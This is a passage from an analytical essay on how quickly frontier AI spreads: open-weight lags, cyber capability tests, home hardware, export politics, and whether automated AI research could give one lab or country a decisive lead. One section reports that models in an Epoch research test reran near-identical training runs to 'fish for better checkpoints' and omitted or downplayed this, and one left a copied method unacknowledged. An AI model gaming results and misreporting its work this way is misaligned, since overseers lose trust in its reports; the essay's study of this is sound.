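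The lag is also longer for some kinds of task than for others. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, but they are closer than an exam to the work an AGI would have to do.

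Developers' unreleased models also add to the lag. Raschka measures the lag from a closed model's public release, and he notes that companies may have privately reached the same scores earlier. If a developer used its first AGI privately for a year, every lag in this section would understate the wait by a year.

For an AI that can do ordinary office work, a lag of six to ten months is probably a better guess than three or four. The shorter figures come from the public tests that developers have the most opportunity to prepare for.

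### Hacking ability

Governments have paid particular attention to the lag in hacking, because it determines how long defenders have before anyone can download the strongest models' hacking abilities without the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

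The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks that required particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

AISI also built simulated company networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at long tasks. The second explanation would matter more for AGI, since most jobs consist of long tasks.

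CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes can both be right, because CAISI compared models available at the same time, while AISI measured how much earlier a closed model had matched GLM-5.2's ability. In the spring of 2026, closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, so a model only a short time behind them was still much less capable.

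*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, October) uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open model by then, GLM-5.3, scored 160. According to Mantell and Stewart, that put it between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162. The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

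Kimi K3.1 Pro has since narrowed the gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and that neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June, so the lag was just under five months. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed roughly the same since July, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

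In June the American government barred all foreigners from using Mythos 5. By November they could download a model that performed about as well in AISI's tests, and the government could not withdraw it with an export order. Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At least one did so slightly sooner and released its model for free download.

### From a data centre to a home computer

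Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but very few people own a computer that can run a model of its kind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that the lag might be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

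Since then the largest open models have grown much faster than the memory on gaming cards. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about one trillion parameters in July 2025. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and a computer needs to hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed.

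If each of Kimi K3's parameters takes four bits, the weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes. The card in Epoch's study, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 44 cards. At $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost $110,000. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each word they produce, but this saves much more calculation than memory because the next word may need a different part.

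Home users therefore depend on smaller models, which have also improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) follows the best open model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout the period. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its score on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on such an index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The increase does show that people can get a far better model without buying a new computer, though the 2026 model fit only after heavy compression.

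A more recent forecast implies a longer wait than Epoch measured. In *The Desktop Frontier*, an AI Engineer talk on running models at home, the speaker predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by about the end of 2027. That would be 18 months after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and about 22 months after the release of the closed model that matched it in AISI's short tasks. This is one enthusiast's estimate, which the speaker called conservative. But a longer wait is consistent with the growth of the best open models, because when they triple in size, small models have a larger gap to close.

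People who can't run a large model at home can still use one without going through its developer. They can rent a server from any company that hosts the weights, and move to another if that company spies on them or raises its prices. A thousand households could buy the 44 cards together for $110 each, though they would have to take turns and pay for the electricity. Shared machines like these may give ordinary people an AGI that is independent of its developer well before they can run one on a desk at home.

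### An example with dates

Suppose a developer has the first AGI in January 2032. Three waits follow, and the measurements suggest a range for each.

The first is the release delay. In 2026 the public waited about three months for lasting access to a Mythos-class model. The example uses one month for a company in a hurry and twelve for a company that is very cautious or wants to keep its AGI to itself.

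The open-weight lag starts when the public can rent the AGI. Raschka's figure for the lag is three months, Epoch's stricter estimate is six months, and the top of the range for private tests is ten months.

Epoch's figure of 6 to 12 months for home hardware already includes the open-weight lag, which averaged about three months at the time. Subtracting that lag leaves roughly three to nine months between the first equally capable open model and one that fits on a gaming card. The forecast for GLM-5.2 is 18 months. The example uses waits of 3, 12 and 18 months.

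| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has AGI | January 2032 | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| The public can rent it | February 2032 | April 2032 | January 2033 |
| Anyone can download an equal model | May 2032 | October 2032 | November 2033 |
| An equal model runs on a home computer | August 2032 | October 2033 | May 2035 |

An AGI that runs at home would arrive 7 to 40 months after the first AGI, with a middle estimate of 21 months. Someone willing and able to pay for a rented one would have it 18 months before someone who insisted on running it at home. In the middle case, hardware accounts for more than half of the total wait.

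If one of the three waits is long, the others probably will be too. A developer that feared misuse enough to hold back its AGI for a year would also try hard to stop others from copying it, and governments might restrict open weights for the same reason. Short waits could also coincide, for instance if several companies reached AGI within weeks of one another and competed for customers. A very short or very long total wait is therefore more likely than if the three waits were independent.

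The example also assumes that AGI will spread the way chatbots have. The first AGI might need far more memory than today's models, or the company that built it might use it to improve AI so quickly that a 21-month lag would leave everyone else too far behind to catch up. Even the slow column assumes that somebody will keep publishing the weights of models near the frontier.

### Why companies give their weights away

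A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may still give it away because it lacks the computers to serve everyone who wants it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity to serve them. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that by releasing the weights, Moonshot could spread its model through other companies' data centres and compete with American rivals that have more data centres of their own.

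Moonshot still tries to earn money from a model before publishing its weights. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those 12 days Moonshot was the only seller, and it charged as much as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. If Moonshot built more data centres, it could profit from a longer period of exclusive sales and would have less to gain from publishing the weights at all.

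Other developers also withhold the weights of some models. Epoch's data from May show that Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, offered the larger Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. Meta warned in 2025 that it would be careful about what it published. Safety work can also delay a release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay was short, since by October GLM-5.3 had become the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

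#### The cost of keeping up

Developers of open models have followed the frontier with much less compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 and took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Kimi K2.5 took far less compute.

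Matching a frontier model costs less than training the first one because the leader has already shown what works, and training methods improve in the meantime. But the follower's costs still rise with the leader's. If a frontier model cost $50 billion to train and a follower could match it for an eleventh of that, the follower would need about $4.5 billion to train a model it planned to give away. Few companies could spend that much, and their investors would want to know how they would recover the money.

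*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, treats their long-term course as more a question of economics than of ability. It expects businesses to use open models increasingly for repetitive work, where a cheap model is good enough and a better one isn't worth the extra cost, and expects that success to attract investment. The investment could fund a healthy supply of small, specialised models without funding an open AGI.

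#### Limits on copying

Some of the savings may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Terms of use that forbid this, like OpenAI's, do little to stop a company in another country, and anyone copying a model can spread their questions over thousands of accounts. Screening for attempts to copy a model, as Anthropic does, may work better, though it also blocks some honest customers.

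The effect on the lag depends on how much open developers rely on copying, which they have little reason to reveal. If they rely on it heavily, they could begin to copy an AGI only once its owner sold access to it, so the open-weight lag would start when the release delay ended. If they mostly use their own research, they could work on an equal model during the delay and might release it soon after the AGI comes out, or even before.

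#### China and the United States

Most of the best open models come from China, so two governments have unusual influence over the supply. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, while the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies had published nothing comparable, the lag would have been nearly twice as long. After a ban, people would keep any Chinese models they had already downloaded, so the lag would grow gradually, by a day each day, until another country's developers published something better.

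In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

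As drafted, the rules would not affect existing weights and would probably delay new ones only slightly. But new weights would still need a simplified licence, which officials could refuse if they thought a model too useful to rivals or too dangerous. They seem most likely to do so for an AGI, so the exemption is much less reassuring about an AGI than about the next Kimi.

American politicians also object to Chinese open-weight AI models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report on American companies' growing use of these models, which they call a security risk. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

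Such a ban would not stop a student in Ohio from downloading Kimi, and it would not apply in Kenya. It might still reduce the business that gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their models. The chairs also want the United States to develop its own open models. If the government paid for them, the supply of open models would depend less on decisions in Beijing, and the lag might not grow much if Chinese developers stopped publishing.

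### Whether an open model will take the lead

Open models have come close to first place several times. On Epoch's measure, Llama 3.1 405B tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. Shen reported in July 2026 that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. When Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, by 58 to 55. Willison wrote that no open or soon-to-be-open model had ever scored so close to the frontier.

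Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the date in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* from how long open models had taken to match closed ones on Artificial Analysis's index. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. That is a small miss by the standards of AI forecasting, but it illustrates the trouble with extending a shrinking lag to zero, because closed developers keep advancing while open developers catch up.

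SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, found this pattern when it compared models on the tests that mattered in each period. In 2023, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. But by then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, and DeepSeek didn't publish one until a month later.

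The newsletter Interconnects expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. One of its bets for 2026 is that closed developers could pull further ahead by continually training models on feedback from their users. A developer that releases its weights sees little of how people use the model, because they run it on their own machines or other companies'. The companies with the most customers would then have an advantage that competitors couldn't reproduce from published research.

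An open developer might still take the lead for a while, especially if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models could by itself put an open model ahead under Raschka's method, which counts only models that the public can use, even if Anthropic had a better model it had not released.

A company in second place has good reasons to publish its model's weights, since free weights win it users who would otherwise pay the leader. A company with the best model could sell access at a high price, and its government might not let it publish weights that foreign armies could use. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro when a better model was already on sale. Nobody knows whether it would have done the same if Kimi had been an AGI and no rival had a model to match it.

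## Whether one developer or country will pull away

Rivals can tolerate being a few months behind as long as AI improves at a steady pace. That could change if AI takes over AI research, because the first company to automate its research might then improve its AI too fast for the others to catch up. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* says that companies "stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating first".

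The speed-up could be large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI did about as much research as people, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

### How four months could become forty

Suppose the leading company automates its research in January and from then on makes ten months of ordinary progress every month, where "ordinary" means at the pace before automation. A rival is four months behind in everything, so it automates its research in May and gets the same tenfold speed-up. The table shows where each company stands in months of ordinary progress, with zero as the point where a company can automate its research.

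| | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| March | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| May | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| September | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The rival is still four months behind, so in September it has what the leader had in May. But the leader now makes as much progress in four months as it would ordinarily make in 40. Forty months before December 2026, the best publicly available model was GPT-4, and a company that had nothing better today could not compete with one that had a current model.

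As long as the rival follows the same path four months later, the gap equals the progress the leader made in the last four months. If the leader worked at 20 times the ordinary pace over that period, it would be ahead by 80 months of ordinary progress. At twice the ordinary pace, it would be ahead by eight months, which is worth a lot of money but is probably not enough to overpower anyone.

Even a gap of 40 months might not be decisive, because better AI does not immediately produce better weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A leader might therefore have far better hacking tools than its rivals well before it had better missiles, which take time to build and test.

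### What would shrink the gap

**A ceiling on progress** would let the rival catch up. Suppose AI can't improve beyond 50 months of ordinary progress after automation. The leader reaches that limit in June, and the rival closes the gap by reaching it in October. The leader would still have been at least 20 months ahead from March until August, so a ceiling helps only if the leader does nothing irreversible in the meantime. Progress might instead slow down as improvements get harder to find. The leader would face the hard problems first, and if they slowed it to five times the ordinary pace, the gap would fall to 20 months.

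**Copying** shortens the delay. If the rival could reproduce each advance within a month, the gap would be ten months of progress instead of 40. Companies copy one another by hiring each other's staff, reading published research and training on a competitor's output, and spies can steal model weights. Anthropic is evidently concerned about copying. When the evaluation group METR studied the pace of its research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

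Copying a leading developer could become harder once AI automates research, which is when a lead would matter most. The company would need fewer people who might leave with its secrets, and it could keep its newest models private so that nobody else could train on their answers. But anyone who stole the models' weights would also get the automated researcher.

A shortage of compute would limit the speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which an AI's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, so faster research improves only the methods. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

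According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms and better techniques after the main training run have each added a factor of about three a year. Together that is roughly a 40-fold gain each year. To make two years of progress in one, a company would need a gain of about 1,640-fold (40.5 squared). If its compute still grew 4.5-fold, better methods would have to supply a factor of 364 instead of 9. Methods would then have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before, since log 364 ÷ log 9 is about 2.7.

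Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. With the same chips, making research 2.7 times as fast takes about seven times (2.7²) as much labour. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times as much labour, which she raises to about ten because researchers find the easy ideas early. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

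In the same model, the tenfold speed-up in the example requires methods to improve about 16 times as fast. That takes about 260 times as much labour, and more as ideas get harder to find, so the gap between a doubling and a tenfold speed-up is much larger than it sounds. A company might still get there if AI systems that do research became cheap enough, but those systems would need chips too. Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI improves itself without people and only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

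### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI had done. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

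Somebody else should check a model's ratings of its own contribution. The share of tasks Claude does is also different from how much it speeds up the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up is probably higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

METR's study is better evidence because it measured how fast the models improved. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. Anthropic let METR use its AI for free but did not pay it. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The recent pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according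 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower number. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the company has sped up less than it seems, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do.

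*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Both conclusions are important to the argument for a decisive lead, and both rest partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. Cotra adds that Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times as fast with the company's internal models, which is close to what her calculation requires, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

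Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at roughly twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

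Much of the acceleration is invisible from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models rule out a reading that public models alone could support, in which progress was steady apart from one jump, at Mythos. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.)

Progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The reasoning models came from a new training method that competitors adopted within months. An acceleration of that kind speeds up every developer, so none gains a lasting lead.

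#### Google's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its strongest model, came out the same month. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Argon scored above the company's trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

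On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His statement and the October finding could both be true, since AI might contribute a lot to each new model without making the long-run trend any steeper. Google's research might also have sped up during the autumn. But the October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes new figures, because it is based on measurements rather than a remark in an interview.

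#### Tests of whole research projects

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do research without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a new training method. It compared their work with a recent method developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

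GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, mostly by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 failed to improve on the starting point. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out.

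The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with an unacknowledged partial copy of the method. Carrying out an idea was therefore difficult for the models even when the idea was already available to them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

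These tests covered three papers in total, and the models are already several months old. Their results are also compatible with METR's estimate. An AI that chooses bad ideas and exaggerates its results can't replace a research team, but it can make a good team much faster if people choose the ideas and check the results. This arrangement seems able to double the pace of research, but a tenfold speed-up would be difficult because people would have to judge ten times as many results in the same time. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's own figures that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the trend he uses began only in February.

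### Who has the compute

If automated research lets developers make faster progress by using more chips, whoever has the most chips will have an advantage that rivals can't copy by stealing files. Three American companies already control most of the world's AI compute, and the United States and China hold most of the compute that runs the leading systems.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If both trends continued, Anthropic's spending would rise by a third each year relative to OpenAI's. At that rate, a company that began with half its rival's budget would match it in about two and a half years. Newcomers face a much larger gap, because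 few could raise even what Anthropic spends in three months.

Anthropic has to spend some of this money on serving its customers rather than on research. It also gets much of its compute from other companies, including Amazon and Google, and Google develops competing models. Google's supply of its own AI chips is growing too. Broadcom, which helps produce them, shipped the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice the computing power it shipped in the second.

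China's largest data centre projects look small next to America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. This estimate compares two sites rather than the countries' total compute. Site size still matters, because a single training run is easier to organise in one huge data centre than across many small ones.

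### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked its members and partner institutes how many organisations would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, received between 30 April and 16 June 2026, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Of the respondents, 237 answered every section and 119 answered only the first two.

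In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% of respondents expected frontier AI to be concentrated in a few organisations, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Respondents answered on a slider from 0, for two or three organisations, to 100, for dozens. Most answers clustered towards one end or the other, and only 10% fell between 40 and 60, so an average would hide the split. Brandt and Segal suggest that those who expect concentration think better AI will keep requiring more data and compute, which only a few can afford, while those who expect diffusion think new algorithms or chips will make frontier models cheap.

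The survey also asked which events would change the outcome.

| Event | Effect that respondents expected |
|---|---|
| A government nationalises a frontier lab | Concentration (more than 60%) |
| A serious accident affecting national security or public safety | Concentration (more than 60%) |
| A conflict between the United States and China | Concentration (53%) |
| A binding international treaty | Concentration (43%) |
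| A major open-source release of a frontier model | Diffusion (more than 65%) |
| An alliance of poorer countries to build compute | Diffusion (more than 65%) |
| Large protests against AI | Little effect (54%), diffusion (25%), concentration (22%) |

Brandt and Segal were surprised by the answer about a treaty, and suggest that respondents were thinking of nuclear agreements, which limit how many countries have the weapons. Respondents seem too confident in their answer about open source, because a group that downloads a frontier model still needs a research team and a lot of compute to build the next one.

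The sample is far from representative. Among respondents who gave their details, 84% were based in North America, 5% in Europe, 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, and less than 1% in each of Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, so the results are weak evidence of what people outside the leading countries expect. Respondents also skewed old, with 41% aged 65 or over and only 1% under 35. Only 10% worked for AI labs or companies that build AI infrastructure, and 39% placed themselves in the top two categories on a five-point scale of familiarity with the technology.

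The share of respondents who expected concentration fell with age, from 61% of those aged 35 to 49 to 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. Weighting the three groups equally would raise the overall share from 46% to about 49%, so the surplus of older respondents does not explain the even split. But the differences between age groups do show how much the overall figure depends on whom the council asked.

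The answers also aren't forecasts of a decisive lead, because someone who expected three evenly matched companies to keep one another in check would count as expecting concentration. The survey is most useful as evidence that well-informed people disagree about how expensive frontier AI will be.

### A lead among companies

At present speeds, no company looks able to pull decisively ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which come from different companies, top Epoch's capability index. When Epoch tried both on its own staff's work in November, neither met the standard it expects of an employee. If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace and a rival at 1.4 times, Anthropic would gain on its rival each year by six months of progress at the old pace. That would be a large commercial advantage, but Anthropic would need more than six years to get 40 months ahead of a rival that started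 level with it.

The first company to automate its research may not be the one with the most compute. In Cotra's model, a rival with four times the experimental compute and the same research labour works twice as fast. In the earlier example, such a rival would be 40 months behind in May, when it would start making 20 months of progress every month. The leader would still be making ten, so the rival would catch up in September. A small lead in research can therefore disappear if a competitor with more compute automates soon enough, and Google could be such a competitor.

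Leaders can also give up part of their lead. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. At twice the ordinary pace of research, a six-week delay sets the company back by at most 12 weeks of ordinary progress, because smaller research projects continue. At ten times the pace, the same delay could set it back by more than a year. As its research sped up, a company would find voluntary pauses much harder to accept unless its competitors stopped too.

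A decisive lead could still appear within months if one company came close to fully automating its AI research and the others did not. Outsiders might not notice, because the models would be private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee it and how they divide their compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its own risk assessors have. These measures would help reveal a runaway lead only if all the leading companies adopted them and did not withhold the most important figures.

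### A lead among countries

An American lead over China is more plausible than one company's lead over the rest, because the United States has several of the strongest developers and much larger data centres. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that open-source AI would fade and that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. He wanted the labs to guard those algorithms and their model weights as closely as state secrets.

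Two years later, a review of the essay's main predictions found three on track, two still open and two too early to grade. It graded only the prediction about open source wrong. Chinese open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones, cost much less, and included real innovations by the company DeepSeek. The reviewer argued that if DeepSeek and others had also trained on American models' answers, this would only confirm that secrecy had failed to protect the lead.

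Critics of the review replied that open models were still well behind and investors were putting large sums into closed ones. The reviewer accepted that secrecy might delay China without denying it the technology, and would reconsider the grade if the lag exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

That fairly describes the past two years, but it is much weaker evidence about a period of automated research, when a leader might need only a few months to pull away. If progress were ten times faster, a lag of three to six months would equal 30 to 60 months of progress at the ordinary pace.

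Compute would also matter more than it does now. Suppose China had a tenth of America's compute and automated its research four months later. If both countries had the same amount of research labour, Cotra's square-root rule would give China a speed-up of about 3.2 times, compared with 10 for the United States. A year after the United States automated its research, China would be about 95 months of ordinary progress behind. But automated researchers run on chips, so a country with a tenth of the compute might also have only a tenth of the researchers. China would then get no speed-up, and after the same year it would be 112 months behind, or more than nine years.

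Chinese developers have so far kept within months of the frontier with far less compute, which this model would not predict. They have done so partly by learning from what the leaders publish and sell. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would lose much of that help and have to rely on their own research, spies and people who changed jobs. The American advantage would then depend more on security inside the labs, as Aschenbrenner argued, even though he was wrong about open source.

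Even a nine-year lead in AI would not guarantee that one country could dominate another. China has nuclear weapons, so the United States could not safely overpower it without a reliable way to stop their use. Developing one might take new sensors, missiles and years of production as well as better software. China could also respond while it still had time, for example by sabotaging data centres or threatening the supply of chips from Taiwan. A company has no comparable deterrent against a rival that pulls ahead, but it can turn to courts and governments.

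*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries before research speeds up, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across those countries. This would give America's allies something to bargain with. Most other countries would have little leverage over the United States or China, since the rest of the world holds only about a tenth of the compute behind the leading systems.

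## Whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders

Spreading frontier AI among many companies and countries would make it harder for any one of them to dominate the rest. It would also give more people the means to cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. Wide access could still be safer overall if it strengthened defences faster than it added attackers.

### The arithmetic of many holders

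Suppose each holder of an AGI has a chance *p* of attempting something that would be a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and defences stop a share *d* of such attempts. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. The table uses one in a million for *p* as an illustration, because nobody has measured it.

| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe without defences | Chance if defences stop 99% of attempts |
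|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 1 billion | Near certain | Near certain |

With a billion holders, about ten attempts would succeed on average even if defences stopped 99% of them. To bring the risk of any attempt succeeding back down to 1%, defences would have to stop 99.999%. Each time the number of holders doubles, defences must halve the share of attempts that get through to keep the risk the same. People who argue that more holders means more defenders therefore need to show that defences improve at least this fast.

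The formula assumes that each holder succeeds or fails independently, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that reliance on shared models could make failures correlated. Holders would also face the same defences. Suppose those defences are equally likely to be perfect or to miss 2% of attempts. They still stop 99% on average, but a billion holders now create about a 50% chance of catastrophe instead of near certainty. If the defences do miss 2%, about 20 attempts succeed. Shared weaknesses therefore raise both the chance that no disaster happens and the chance that several happen together.

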